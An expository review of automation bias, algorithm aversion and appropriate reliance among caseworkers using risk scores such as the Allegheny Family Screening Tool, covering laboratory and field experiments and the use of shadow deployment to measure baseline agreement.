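# Automation bias in caseworker decision support, and the use of shadow deployment against it

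## Risk scores in casework, and what it means to rely on one

Public agencies that protect children, pay benefits or find work for the unemployed have more cases than their staff can study closely, and many now give caseworkers risk scores to help sort them. A *risk score* is a number computed from records that estimates how likely a defined outcome is for a person or family, or ranks them by that likelihood. The caseworker, who sees the score alongside the rest of the file, usually still makes the decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers mostly test the models behind such scores for predictive accuracy, although the effect on people depends on what staff do with the prediction.

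Staff can err by following a score when they have reason to know better, which psychologists call automation bias, or by setting it aside when it would have helped. Child protection hotlines are useful for studying both errors because researchers have examined these hotlines at length. Much of that research concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016.

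### From the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher phones the Allegheny hotline about two siblings, aged six and nine, who have come to school in dirty clothes for weeks and say they have no food at home. She has seen no injuries. State law requires the county to investigate the gravest allegations at once, but the county has discretion over the rest, which it classes as general protective services referrals. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The teacher's call is the kind of report that staff find hard to gauge, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) gave unsafe or unsanitary living conditions as an example.

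A call screener takes down the account, which comes directly or through the state hotline, a route described in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other household members, and looks the family up in the county's data warehouse, which links child welfare files with jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. One click then produces a score from 1 to 20. The tool scores every child on the referral, including those the caller did not describe as victims, and displays only the highest score. Some families have too few records to score, and in April 2017 about one referral in ten had no score.

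The screener recommends whether to send a report for investigation (*screen it in*) or close it without one (*screen it out*), and a supervisor decides. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, and in a review of April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported more than 80 decisions a day. If the supervisor screens the siblings in, neither the investigator who visits the home nor any caseworker who takes over later sees the score. The score can therefore influence the decision to investigate, but the people who decide whether to open a case or seek a child's removal do not see it.

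Screeners are an example of what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats" in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. The term covers police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have wide discretion because no rulebook can foresee every case, and they never have enough time or resources to meet demand. They cope by sorting people into types, rationing their attention and using shortcuts. In Lipsky's account, these routines become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the statute provides.

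Hotline screeners took shortcuts before they had risk scores. They had to digest large volumes of records quickly and often relied heavily on the nature of the allegation instead, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the second version of the model. A score can correct that habit, but relying on the score can also become a new shortcut, since reading a number takes less effort than reading a family's history. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers have to study such decisions inside the agency, where time is limited and resources are scarce, and criticizes most experiments for isolating the decision task from those conditions.

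### What the number predicts

The second version of the Allegheny model estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the referral. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that outcome, partly because a high score could reflect repeated calls about the same issue in a custody dispute, and partly because Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage.

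The developers used removal as a stand-in for maltreatment because the agency records removals, while nobody can observe the true rate of maltreatment. They acknowledge the concern that such a model may predict the system's response to a family as well as the danger to a child. To check the scores, they compared them with hospital records and found that the odds of a hospital encounter for injury were 1.73 times as high for children with a high-risk referral as for others. It is easy to confuse the predicted risk of removal with the risk of harm. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The developers also trained the model only on reports that staff had screened in, so the score estimates the likelihood of removal after an investigation.

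The scale ranks children from 1 to 20, and each step covers five per cent of the child records. A 20 places a child in the highest twentieth, and the older sibling's 16 places her in the top quarter. The score alone does not show how likely a child is to be removed from home. A similar tool in a large Colorado county displayed that estimated probability in a corner of the screen. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that it was under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a 15 and 48 per cent for a 20. A child with a 15 therefore ranks above about 70 per cent of the others but still has about six chances in seven of staying at home. Staff knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, yet they appear to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

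The ranking contains errors too. Statisticians measure its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in removal scored higher than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random scores would give 0.5. The Colorado model and the second Allegheny version both reach about 0.76, so each puts roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order. A score from a model with this accuracy cannot establish whether the teacher is right about the siblings.

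The Colorado score takes no account of what the caller says. The developers could not have used details of incoming calls, which never reached the state servers that ran the model, and they intended the score to complement what staff had just heard. Trainers illustrated this with two examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse will tend to score low, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history may score high on a day when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, and then staff should not investigate. Allegheny's first version also left out the allegation. The second included it because leaving it out might have made the tool less credible to screeners. Both choices have a drawback. A score based on history alone gives staff a clear reason to depart from it, while a score that includes the allegation partly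 repeats information they have already weighed.

### Advice, defaults and queues

The Colorado tool is advisory, and no score triggers an automatic action. A team of about five workers listen to the report read aloud, look up the score if they choose, and discuss the case until they agree.

In Allegheny, some scores also set a default. Under the 2019 rules, a score above 17 triggered a "high-risk protocol" if the referral included a child aged 16 or younger. The software marked the report for investigation, and a supervisor who disagreed had to write down why. The protocol covered 24 per cent of referrals, although only 15 per cent of child records scored 18 to 20, as one would expect when the highest-scoring child sets the score for the whole household. A low-risk protocol recommended closing a further 4 per cent. By April 2024 the county had widened the low-risk rule, and staff saw the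 protocol's name instead of a number. The siblings' score of 16 falls under neither rule, so their supervisor is free to decide either way.

Other agencies use scores to order a queue of cases. *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a highly critical Defector article, reports that New York City's Administration for Children's Services has run predictive models since 2018 and maintains that they simply prioritise cases for employees to review. The agency gives this as a reason why the models need no public oversight. The reason is weak where employees don't have time to review every case, because a family near the bottom of the list may then go without a review even though nobody decided to refuse one.

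An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The type of score determines how easy overrides are to detect. If the score sets a default decision, overriding it leaves a written record. If the score is advisory, an analyst has to choose a threshold and treat it as the recommendation. If the score orders a queue, an override means taking a low-ranked case before higher-ranked ones, and the agency may not record who did so.

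### The vocabulary of reliance

*Automation bias* means acting on a system's output, or failing to act because it gave none, despite available information that the system is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides these errors into two kinds, following aviation and medical research.

A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. Suppose the siblings' score is 19 because of the jail record of a man who moved out two years ago. The teacher mentioned on the phone that he had moved out, and the screener has this in her notes, but she still recommends an investigation because of the score.

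An *omission error* is missing a case that needed action because the system did not flag it. The Allegheny software matches records by probability and sometimes fails to link two entries for the same person, so the score leaves out whatever is in the second entry. A screener makes this error if she finds a mother's second file, with two earlier findings of neglect in it, and still screens out the report because the tool shows a 4.

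*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing: discounting a system's advice even where it would improve the decision, especially after seeing the system err. A supervisor remembers a child with a score of 3 who ended up in hospital, and then dismisses every high score, including those of families whose records would alarm her if she read them. People often forget that the term applies only when the advice would have helped. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions of training and job programmes for the unemployed. This was disuse, but to call it aversion, one would have to show that the suggestions were better than the caseworkers' own choices.

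Caseworkers may also show *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits their prior view or a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. For example, a screener who thinks badly of one housing estate accepts a score of 18 for a family there, but finds reasons to doubt the same score for a family with a similar record in a suburb he likes. Each decision looks defensible by itself, so the bias shows only when someone compares many of them.

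*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A screener relies appropriately by discounting the 19 because it rests on the absent man's record, and judging the report on what the teacher saw. So does a colleague who lets a well-founded 19 change her mind about a report that sounded trivial. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers still do not agree on how to measure it. Twenty of the experiments studied novices, so the measures have rarely been tested on professionals.

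In casework, it is also hard to say when a risk score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where there is a truth to find, from prognosis, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. If a child with a score of 20 stays safely at home, that does not show the score was mistaken, because about half of Colorado children with that score could be expected to do so. It is more useful to call a score wrong when the software computed it from false or missing data, or when staff know something about the family that would change the estimate.

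### Agreement, overrides and the missing first opinion

Agencies can easily count how often staff decide as the model recommends, but they can misread that count because staff may have made many of the same decisions without the model. Before Allegheny had a tool, its staff screened in about three of every four children whom the model would have marked for investigation. *Baseline agreement* is how often staff who have not seen the score decide as the model would have recommended. If an office agrees with its tool in 80 of 100 cases, and baseline agreement on the same cases was 55, the tool changed at least 25 decisions. If baseline agreement was 78, the tool may have changed as few as two, or more if some changes toward its recommendations were offset by changes away from them. The changed decisions may well have been better than the ones staff would have made without the tool.

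To tell these possibilities apart case by case, one needs to know what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions accordingly:

| Decision before the advice | Advice | Decision after the advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
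| Wrong | Correct | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong-advice cases in the table in which the person kept their first opinion. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct-advice cases in the table in which the person switched to the advice. An office could do well on one ratio and badly on the other, which a single agreement rate would hide. The table omits cases in which the first opinion already matched the advice, because the advice's influence can't be measured in them.

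Overrides are just as ambiguous. Imagine two supervisors who each screen out a report with a score of 19. One knows that an investigator visited the family last week and found the cupboards full, while the other has nine calls waiting. Their decisions look identical in a table of overrides, and even their written reasons may not distinguish them, since people can find a respectable reason after the fact. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts in which caseworkers explained their departures from the score by saying that it emphasized history and left out context. Both complaints describe real features of these tools, but neither shows that a particular departure was right. An override also doesn't prove that the worker distrusts the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker may accept the estimate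 of long-term risk and still decide on other grounds, such as a recent investigation or a shortage of investigators.

A working hotline rarely records staff's independent judgment of a case, because they see the score before they commit to a decision. One remedy is *shadow deployment* (also called shadow mode or a silent trial), which is running a model on live cases and storing its outputs without letting them influence decisions. This provides a baseline that ordinary records lack, which is how often staff and the model agree when staff have not seen the score. It cannot by itself show whether staff defer to the score, because they do not see it.

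## Theories of why staff defer to a score or ignore it

Psychologists first studied deference to machines in aircraft cockpits, and they studied the tendency to ignore machines mostly through forecasting tasks. Most of this research is older laboratory work with students or paid online volunteers. It offers several explanations of how a caseworker might respond to a risk score, and these call for different remedies. When a supervisor approves an incorrect score of 19, the approval looks the same whether she was rushed, persuaded or afraid. Alberdi (2009) warns that terms like "over-reliance" can hide such differences, and that training, a favoured response, does not address every cause. An agency therefore needs to know how the explanations differ in what they predict.

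### The cockpit experiments

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise catch. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates at a desktop flight simulation. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

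Over 100 events, the aid did not flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23 per cent followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. A tool can therefore improve average performance while its users make errors they would not have made alone.

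A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to either kind of error, and telling students that they had to check the aid did not help. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made fewer commission errors (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training), but just as many omission errors. The result for pairs is discouraging for agencies that rely on a supervisor's sign-off, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to do, and a supervisor has more authority than a student acting as co-pilot.

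### Why staff follow a wrong score

Reading a file takes much longer than reading a score. A screener who sees a 4 may stop before she reaches the mother's second file and miss the neglect recorded there. If the score replaces her search, computer logs should show that staff open fewer records once they have a score. The error should also disappear when someone shows them the missing fact.

Skitka tested something close to the second prediction. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable both sources were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01, and students generally chose the more reliable source. The average in a similar study about a car was −0.01. Skitka concluded that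 the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, since people who had both pieces of information did not favour the computer. The inference is indirect, because an imagined emergency with stated reliabilities differs from a busy simulator in other ways too.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of research on automation, put more weight on attention. When people have several tasks at once and a machine usually catches the problems in one of them, they attend to the others. They may then check the machine less often, or look at a contrary reading without taking it in. At a hotline, this account predicts more errors when many calls are waiting and few on a quiet morning, whereas a settled habit of skipping the file would persist on the quiet morning too. The NASA results support the account only in part. Students with the aid missed more events, but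 they followed the moving target no better than the others did, although one might have expected them to do better if they had shifted their attention to it.

A score can also mislead someone who reads every page. *Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust too little. A screener who starts with a score of 19 may take an ambiguous remark about a locked bedroom as a sign of danger, and estimate a higher risk than if she had started with the file. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of screeners the same file and score, showing one group the score before the file and the other group the score after it. If anchoring matters, the first group's estimates will be closer to the score, even when both groups read everything.

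People can also be reluctant to change a first opinion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people who have already made an estimate typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards someone else's advice. They would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway.

Staff may also follow a score that they have read carefully and do not believe. Under Allegheny's early rules, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report that the software had marked for investigation. A screener who thinks a visit would be pointless may accept the default anyway, because arguing takes time and someone else will make the visit. If this explanation is right, investigations should jump at the threshold for marking a report, and the jump should shrink when the agency drops the approval requirement. Anchoring or skimming should produce only a small rise between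 scores of 17 and 18, because families with those scores have nearly the same estimated risk.

Fear of blame gives a screener a reason to follow a high score even when she thinks it is wrong, but no similar reason to follow a low one. If a child dies after she closed a report with a high score, such as 19, the score is on file and an inquiry will find it. If she sends an investigator to a family that did not need one, few people outside the family will hear about it. We would therefore expect staff to override high scores less readily than low ones, and the difference to grow after a child's death makes the news.

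Being answerable for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. The pattern also may not hold at a hotline, where a screener may expect to answer for a child's death however carefully she made the decision.

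When the same pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A caseworker's sincere account of what she checked could contain similar mistakes, so logs of the records she opened would be better evidence.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people neglect good advice, from five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In three of them, people used admissions data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model was more accurate at both tasks using the same data. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the airline task.

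In four of the studies, some participants saw the model's forecasts alongside the right answers, some saw a person's, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. The human forecaster was the participant in most of the studies and a stranger in the last.

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies, this effect was statistically significant even among those who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, but seeing the human's larger mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

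Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

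Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then guesses 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight for advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 0.30 for advice labelled as other people's, equivalent to a second guess of 149. Logg and colleagues called this preference "algorithm appreciation", and found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, on average they expected aversion to the algorithm's advice.

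The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or chose each about equally often. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and less willing once they have seen it make mistakes.

Hotline staff fit neither experiment exactly. Like Logg and colleagues' participants, they are not shown past scores alongside the right answers. But they are experienced, and experience seems to matter. When 70 American national security professionals and 301 online volunteers made the same forecasts, the professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy suffered. The groups also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

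Later reviews have changed how these experiments should be read. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review, which covered mostly experiments on novices, concerned appropriate reliance. By that standard, a weight of 0.45 can't be judged without knowing how accurate the advice was. In their 2025 survey of decision systems in public institutions, Liu and colleagues put more emphasis on the organisation around the worker, including its resources, its goals and whether front-line staff share them. The older experiments left most of this out. Both reviews give reason to test the psychological mechanisms on professionals in working agencies before assuming that they operate there, though neither disproves them.

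### Why staff ignore a useful score

Staff at a hotline will remember the child who scored 3 and ended up in hospital, but not the hundreds who scored 3 and came to no harm. A screener who handled that child's case may trust the next low score less, and eventually pay little attention to any score. If Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation applies, she should use the scores less after such a case, even if the tool is as accurate as ever, and she should lose less trust in a colleague who makes a similar mistake.

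False alarms can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Staff who receive so many alerts may stop responding to them, which may be reasonable when the tool is this inaccurate.

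A screener may also accept that a score is accurate but think it measures the wrong thing. She may accept a 19 as a measure of the family's long-term risk, but close the report because the caller has described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. If this is why staff depart from scores, their departures should cluster among families with long histories and thin allegations. A more accurate model would not reduce these departures, because it would still predict removal from home. More broadly, Liu and colleagues warn that front-line staff who disagree with the aims of a reform may ignore the tool that comes with it.

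Caseworkers often say that the score leaves out what they know, and sometimes they are right. For instance, no database records that a grandmother moved in last month and now cooks for the children. A screener who learns this from the caller has good reason to lower her estimate of the risk. This explanation predicts that staff will override the score mainly when they have a specific fact like this, and that those decisions will turn out better than the score's recommendation. If staff are just overconfident, they will also override it when they have no such fact, and their decisions will be worse. Expertise does not guarantee good overrides, since the national security professionals knew their field well and still lost accuracy by discounting the advice.

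A simpler theory is that middling scores have little influence because they add little information. A 10 on a scale of 20 places a child near the middle of the ranking, so a screener who already thought the family was fairly typical learns almost nothing from it. She goes back to the allegation and decides as she would have without the tool. If so, showing the score should change decisions mainly at the top and bottom of the scale. Setting aside an uninformative score is sensible, but taking the 10 to mean that no action is needed would be a mistake, because the score cannot rule out the danger the caller has just described.

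Finally, staff may resist a score because it threatens their professional autonomy. People who have spent years learning to judge families may see a number as the first step towards replacing them, and insist on their own judgement to show that it is still needed. Laboratory studies offer suggestive evidence. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this comparison is across separate experiments. In a single experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88 per cent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own.

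Overconfidence could also explain both results, because people who think they are good forecasters will prefer their own forecasts whether or not they feel threatened. Giving people some control over the result helps to separate the two explanations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People who only believed they were better forecasters would gain little from making a slight change, so the result suggests that people value control for its own sake. An agency could run a similar test by letting some screeners record a small adjustment to the score and comparing how much weight they give it with how much their colleagues who can't adjust it do.

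### How one worker can do both

Most of these mechanisms depend on the case rather than on personality, so the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. For example, a screener with eight calls waiting on a Monday morning might accept a score of 19 without opening the file, because she is short of time and would need a supervisor's approval to close the report. That afternoon, she might ignore a score of 3 and spend an hour on the records, because the baby's circumstances remind her of the child who ended up in hospital. She may have deferred wrongly in the morning and ignored a sound score in the afternoon, although her general opinion of the tool did not change.

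The direction of the advice also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received wrong sentencing recommendations because of human error. The judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences, and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. An overall measure of their trust would not have shown this difference.

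Averages can hide differences between people too. In Skitka's engine-fire study, the students showed no preference on average between the computer and the gauges, but individually they fell into two clusters, one leaning towards each source. An office could look well balanced in the same way while half its staff followed the score too readily and the other half hardly used it. To find out, an agency would need to compare decisions between workers, and then across different kinds of case for each worker.

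### A cockpit fault and a forecast about a child

The contrast between the two literatures is also partly due to the tasks researchers chose. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnosis, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts. In the NASA simulation, a gauge was either in the red zone or not, so the students could check the aid's instruction within seconds and the experimenters could count every error. Following a wrong instruction was clearly a mistake because the evidence against it was on the screen.

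A forecast about a child offers no such check. About half of the Colorado children with the highest score would stay at home even if the estimates were exact, and a caseworker may count each of these cases as a mistake. Forecasting therefore regularly produces apparent errors, and such errors drove participants away from the model in the 2015 experiments.

A screener may also never learn whether her decision was right, because the decision itself can change or conceal the outcome. If staff investigate a family and the help they arrange keeps the children safely at home, the high score may look like a false alarm. If they close the report, the agency may never learn of later harm. A related difficulty is the *selective labels* problem, in which researchers can observe some outcomes only for cases on which staff chose to act.

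Some parts of casework, however, resemble work in a cockpit. A screener can find out whether the man whose jail record raised the score still lives with the family, or whether the software missed the mother's second file. If she has that information and follows the score anyway, she has made a commission or omission error of the same kind the students made. But neither she nor the supervisor who reviews her decision can look up what will happen to the family over the next two years, so they can't check her doubts about that in the same way.

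## Experiments with hypothetical cases

Nobody can look up what would have happened to a family if the screener had decided differently. Researchers therefore invent cases, or take past cases with known outcomes, and ask people to decide them as an exercise. A short written case of this kind is called a *vignette*. Since no real family depends on the answer, researchers can also deliberately give people wrong advice, which no agency could justify in live cases.

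In a full version of the design, all participants read the same cases and are randomly assigned correct advice, wrong advice or none. Those who get no advice form the control group, which shows how well people decide unaided. Suppose 60 per cent of the control group decide a case correctly, compared with 80 per cent of those given correct advice and 35 per cent of those given wrong advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 25. A tool that was right nine times in ten would raise average accuracy by 15.5 points, and an agency that looked only at the average would not see that wrong advice had made decisions worse. Several well-known experiments lack a control group or a known right answer, which limits what they can show about deference.

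### Benefits caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) used nearly the full design with practising caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from Los Angeles nonprofits. These caseworkers help clients apply for food aid under the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and advise them on many other programmes, but government staff decide who is eligible.

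Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on errors that auditors find in real SNAP cases. At least two auditors confirmed each answer. Thirty-one caseworkers had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers decided in advance which would be wrong, so that some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right 53 per cent of the time and others saw only correct ones.

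Caseworkers without help answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, while those with a chatbot averaged 70 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gain, calculated from the standard errors, is about 17 to 26 points. The gain depended on the chatbot's accuracy. Chatbots that were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time added 8 points (roughly 2 to 14), and those that were right at least 96 per cent of the time added 27 (roughly 22 to 33).

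To separate the effects of correct and wrong advice, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38 | 73 | 18.5 |
| Easy (4) | 75 | 85 | 30 |
| Medium (11) | 54 | 79 | 22 |
| Hard (20) | 22 | 68 | 13 |

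Overall, correct advice raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 19. Caseworkers given wrong advice did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Because the suggestions were assigned at random, some of these caseworkers would have chosen the right answer without a suggestion from the chatbot.

Correct advice added 10 points on easy questions and 45 on hard ones, while wrong advice took away 45 points on easy questions and only 9 on hard ones. A chatbot would therefore have to be right about 81 per cent of the time to improve answers to the easy questions, but only about 17 per cent of the time for the hard ones. The chatbot that the technology company Nava had built for these caseworkers answered 76 to 82 per cent of the test questions correctly. By these figures, it would help a great deal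 with hard questions but make little difference, or do slight harm, on questions that most staff can already answer.

The figures for easy questions are unreliable, however, because there were only four such questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the control group had done, so a question was more likely to count as easy if that group had been lucky on it, which exaggerates the loss. And they picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, which probably misled people more than a typical chatbot error would.

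The same caseworkers also did not follow a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time answered only 76 per cent of questions correctly on average. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65 per cent, when copying every suggestion would have given them 100. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than wrong advice, at least if chatbots keep improving.

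Both failures probably arose because the caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was whether they had accepted earlier ones. The researchers attribute the unused advice to a lack of trust. Inattention may also have contributed, since 37 per cent of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, although those participants' scores were not significantly lower.

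Summaries of this work can oversimplify the results. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that accuracy improved by an average of 40 per cent. This is probably the 21-point gain expressed as a share of the 49 per cent baseline. In Nava's own account of its chatbot, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that such tools help newer staff in particular, but in the experiment years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

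A question about SNAP rules, unlike a forecast about a child, has an answer that caseworkers could look up at work, though the researchers asked participants not to. If experienced staff can't recognise wrong advice about rules they use in their jobs, they are unlikely to be better at recognising a mistaken forecast, unless they know a fact that the software has missed.

### Advice that fits what people already think

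In *‘Just like I thought’*, the Dutch researchers Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked whether officials trust advice mainly when it agrees with them. They recruited 124 police officers for an online experiment about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the officer had to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two locations, and the officer chose where to go.

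The researchers had learned from interviews which location most officers would favour. In the robbery case, this was the one near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended that location to some officers and the less obvious one to others, with or without a sentence of explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

Across 294 completed cases, officers rated recommendations that matched professional judgement a modest 0.38 points higher than those that went against it (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.62). Recommendations that went against their judgement still scored nearly 4.9, above the midpoint of the scale. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following it, though the interval runs from almost no increase to about 60 per cent.

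Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers "do not blindly trust AI technologies", but their data support only the narrower claim that officers trust advice somewhat more when it fits their professional judgement. The experiment had no correct choice between the two locations, so an officer who followed advice that conflicted with their own judgement had not necessarily made a mistake. The original design also included a group that received no recommendation, but the researchers excluded it from the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. The analysis therefore cannot show how many officers would have gone to the recommended location anyway.

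Their work builds on three experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration. In the first, 605 citizens judged teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave the same result.

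Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, but they tested for something narrower than the bias as usually defined. If people follow bad predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert equally often, they may still be deferring to both against the evidence. A screener who approves a mistaken score of 19 makes the same error whether or not she would have accepted it from a colleague.

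The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They ran this third study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination by the tax authorities, and suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. That explanation is plausible but untested. Civil servants may also differ from other citizens in ways unrelated to the scandal, or may hide prejudice more carefully from researchers.

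### When the person, the tool or both are biased

The influence of computed advice can differ between groups even if nobody intends it to. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants. Only some participants saw a computed risk assessment. Those who did still made worse predictions than the assessment alone, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own.

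Showing the assessment also led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. This could happen if people accept high scores more readily for Black defendants and low scores more readily for white defendants. Testing the software alone would miss this effect, which arises from how people use the score. Green and Chen therefore argue that agencies should evaluate the decisions people make with a tool as well as the tool's accuracy. Their participants were not judges or court staff, so the experiment shows that such an effect is possible but not how large it would be in a courtroom.

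In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were as likely to follow a generic AI system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of the two systems. Human oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

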